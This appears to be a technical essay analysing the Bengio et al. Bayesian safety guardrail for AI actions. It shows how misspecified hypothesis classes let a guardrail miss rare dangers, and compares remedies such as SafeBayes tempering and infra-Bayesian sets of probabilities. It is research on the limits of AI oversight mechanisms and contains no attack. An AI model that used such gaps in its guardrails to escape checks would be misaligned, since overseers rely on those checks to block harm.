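Under the theorem, the probability that the Predictor is dangerous is at most C × R at every step of training. Suppose we group randomly initialised networks by training loss, which measures their distance from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

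The proof takes a few lines, but the guarantee's usefulness depends on how large C and R are. Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. They argue that R is small because serious harm requires many matching errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, which requires the guardrail to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence is doubtful here because a Predictor that misreads one common warning sign could make thousands of these errors.

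No computer can calculate the exact posterior, so the claims about accuracy describe the limit that the Predictor approaches with enough data and computation. The paper assumes this convergence instead of proving it. Before the Predictor converges, designers should leave wide margins and let the system abstain when it is uncertain, but the paper leaves the size of the error to future work. The safety theorem also applies to partly trained Predictors, which is its main advantage over a result about the limit, but it does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

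The paper acknowledges that the posterior can be "mistaken under misspecification, insufficient data, or a bad prior". The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm rather than actual harm, so it holds even if the true model is missing from the hypotheses. But a Predictor that faithfully reproduces a wrong posterior can then count as safe. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises the hazards that matter. LawZero likewise calls the work "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

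### A rare danger that no theory includes

Suppose neither of the two theories about the AI's actions is true. In ordinary situations, an action causes harm with probability 0.5%. In a rare situation, which the AI meets once in 1,000 cases, the probability is 50%. Nine in ten runs of 100 observations don't include the rare situation, and more than half contain no harm. After a run with no harm, the odds in favour of the 1% theory are about 14,000 to one. If the run contained a single harmful action, they would still be above 1,000 to one.

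The rule for independent data now picks the 1% theory. If α is small enough, the rule for dependent data keeps the 10% theory on its list and gives a bound of 10%. Both figures are far below the true risk of 50% in the rare situation. Neither theory distinguishes the two situations, so the guardrail cannot either. With the 10% theory on the list, a limit below 10% blocks every action, and a higher limit allows every action, even in the rare situation.

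More data make the learner more confident without revealing the problem. In 10,000 observations we can expect about 55 harmful actions, five of them in the rare situation. The odds in favour of the 1% theory are then more than 10³⁵⁶ to one. An auditor who compared the theory's prediction of 100 harmful actions with the record would think the theory too pessimistic.

### Learning when every theory is wrong

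Statisticians measure how far a theory is from the truth by relative entropy, the average of log(p/q), where p is the true probability of what happens and q is the probability the theory gives it. If the truth is not among the hypotheses, the posterior usually concentrates on the closest theory, the one with the smallest relative entropy. Bengio and colleagues note that their convergence theorem for independent data can be adapted to show this. By the same algebra, the harm bound then covers the risk predicted by the closest theory, which may be lower than the true risk.

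In the example, the relative entropy is 0.003 for the 1% theory and 0.085 for the 10% theory. The rare situation contributes only 0.0016 of the 0.003, although the 1% theory understates the risk there by a factor of 50. Relative entropy weights each error by how often it occurs, regardless of how much damage it does. A theory that gave the correct 50% for the rare situation but 10% elsewhere would lose posterior probability to the 1% theory almost as quickly as the plain 10% theory does.

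If two wrong theories are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues prove this for a fair coin and two theories that are biased by the same amount in opposite directions. If the first theory gives heads a probability of 60% and the second gives it 40%, each head multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which puts the odds at 4 × 10¹⁷ to one in favor of one of the wrong theories. The odds later swing just as far the other way, and they keep swinging back and forth forever.

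Even if one theory is closest to the truth, the posterior may not concentrate on it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show this with ordinary curve fitting. For each data point, they toss a fair coin. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The best prediction of y is therefore zero everywhere, which the simplest model in the class can produce. The class also contains polynomials up to degree 50. All its models wrongly assume that the noise is equally strong at every point, when half the points have none.

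With 100 data points, standard Bayesian learning overfits, even though half of the points lie exactly on the right line. This happens because it averages over models. An average of many curves that pass near the origin and spread out elsewhere can imitate noise that is weak at zero and strong elsewhere, which no single model in the class can do. This average gives the data a high probability but predicts y poorly.

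Grünwald and van Ommen then let y depend on four inputs and gave the learner models with up to 50 or 100 inputs. When the assumption about noise was correct, the additional models did no harm. When it was wrong, the learner needed much more data to recover with 100 inputs than with 50, and the results suggest that it would never recover with infinitely many. They call the example "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. Even so, the example disproves the common belief that Bayesian learning reliably finds the closest model. Some theorems show that it does under certain conditions, but those conditions are stronger than the ones needed when a model is correct.

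### Larger classes and a "none of these" option

The safety case is meant to avoid the problem by using an enormous class, which contains every causal model that a computer program can express and gives shorter programs a higher prior. This class would include a theory with the rare danger. If that theory's prior is one in a million, α must be below 10⁻⁸ for 99% confidence. After about 200 harmless observations, the 10% theory drops off the list. With a limit of 2%, the guardrail then allows ordinary actions and blocks those in the rare situation, as it should.

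But the class also contains theories that predict a similar danger in other untested situations where none exists. Ordinary data do not contradict these theories, so the guardrail blocks nearly everything unfamiliar. This overcaution gets worse as the true theory gets more complex. If each extra bit of program length halves the prior, a theory that needs 1,000 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. If α is set low enough to keep such a theory on the list when it is true, the 10% theory would stay on the list for about 7,300 harmless observations instead of 200.

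No computer can run all these programs, so any real system can search only a small part of the class and may miss the truth. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses which guarantees remain when the truth is outside the class. The learner's total prediction loss still exceeds that of any theory in the class by at most a fixed amount, the logarithm of one over the theory's prior. But the known results about good actions require the truth to be in the class. In the example, the learner predicts almost as well as the 1% theory over the whole run, which gives no protection in the rare situation.

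A designer could instead add a hypothesis that stands for "none of these". Updating its probability requires specifying how likely the data would be if it were true. Suppose the hypothesis has a prior of 1% and treats harm and no harm as equally likely. After 100 harmless observations, its posterior is below 10⁻³⁰, so its weight is negligible before the AI meets the rare situation. If the designer instead defines the hypothesis to fit the data as well as the best theory does, it keeps roughly its starting weight forever. The designer must also choose the probability of harm it predicts. If that is 100%, the cautious rule blocks every action, and any lower figure is a guess.

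A related option is to test whether the best theory fits and stop the system if it does not. After 100 observations, the 1% theory predicts one harmful action and none has happened, so the theory passes the test. After 10,000 observations, it predicts 100 and only 55 have happened. That gap is clear, but it suggests that the risk is lower than 1%. A designer who responded by lowering the estimate everywhere would make the guardrail worse.

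### Tempered posteriors

A tempered posterior gives the data less weight by raising each theory's probability for an observation to a power η between zero and one. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with a method called SafeBayes. For each candidate value, it goes through the data in order, calculates how badly a theory drawn at random from the current posterior would predict the next point, and adds up the losses. It then selects the value with the smallest total.

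In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the experiments with 50 and 100 inputs, it did slightly worse than standard Bayesian learning when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong. The method has to recompute the posterior for every candidate η, and a smaller η means slower learning even when the theories are right. The main convergence theorem covers only an average of all the posteriors so far. It also requires that no theory fits any observation better than another theory does by more than a fixed factor.

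Tempering helps the learner find the best theory in the class, but it cannot add a missing one. With η = 0.4, the odds after 100 harmless actions would be 45 to one instead of 14,000 to one. The 10% theory would stay on the cautious list longer, but the highest possible bound would still be 10%.

### Sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges each action by the worst distribution in the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open, whereas an ordinary hypothesis has to give a probability to everything that might happen. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which each hypothesis makes a prediction about only one recommended action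 in each state and allows any outcome for the others.

For the AI with the rare danger, a suitable hypothesis would be that the risk is at most 1% in ordinary situations and anywhere from 0 to 100% elsewhere. This range includes the true risk, even though the designer knows nothing about the danger. The guardrail allows ordinary actions and blocks actions in the rare situation, where the worst case is 100%. A long run of ordinary observations supports the 1% limit without making the guardrail less cautious in the rare situation. In ordinary Bayesian learning with the two original theories, the same observations also made the learner more confident about the rare situation.

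The drawback is that the agent gives up opportunities wherever a hypothesis doesn't specify what will happen, even in harmless situations. The theory also measures success by a weaker standard. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), regret is the shortfall from the best payoff that the correct hypothesis guarantees in the worst case, so an agent can have low regret and still earn much less than was possible. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage in worst-case performance, which is what these agents are designed for.

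The guarantee also still needs a weaker form of realizability, in which the truth lies inside at least one of the sets. The designer can meet this condition with much less knowledge than a complete theory requires, as with the conservative grid models in Guaranteed Safe AI. But someone still has to decide which situations are ordinary. Suppose the sensors cannot distinguish the rare situation from the others. A hypothesis that limits the risk to 1% in everything that looks ordinary then excludes the truth, and the guardrail allows the action with a 50% risk.
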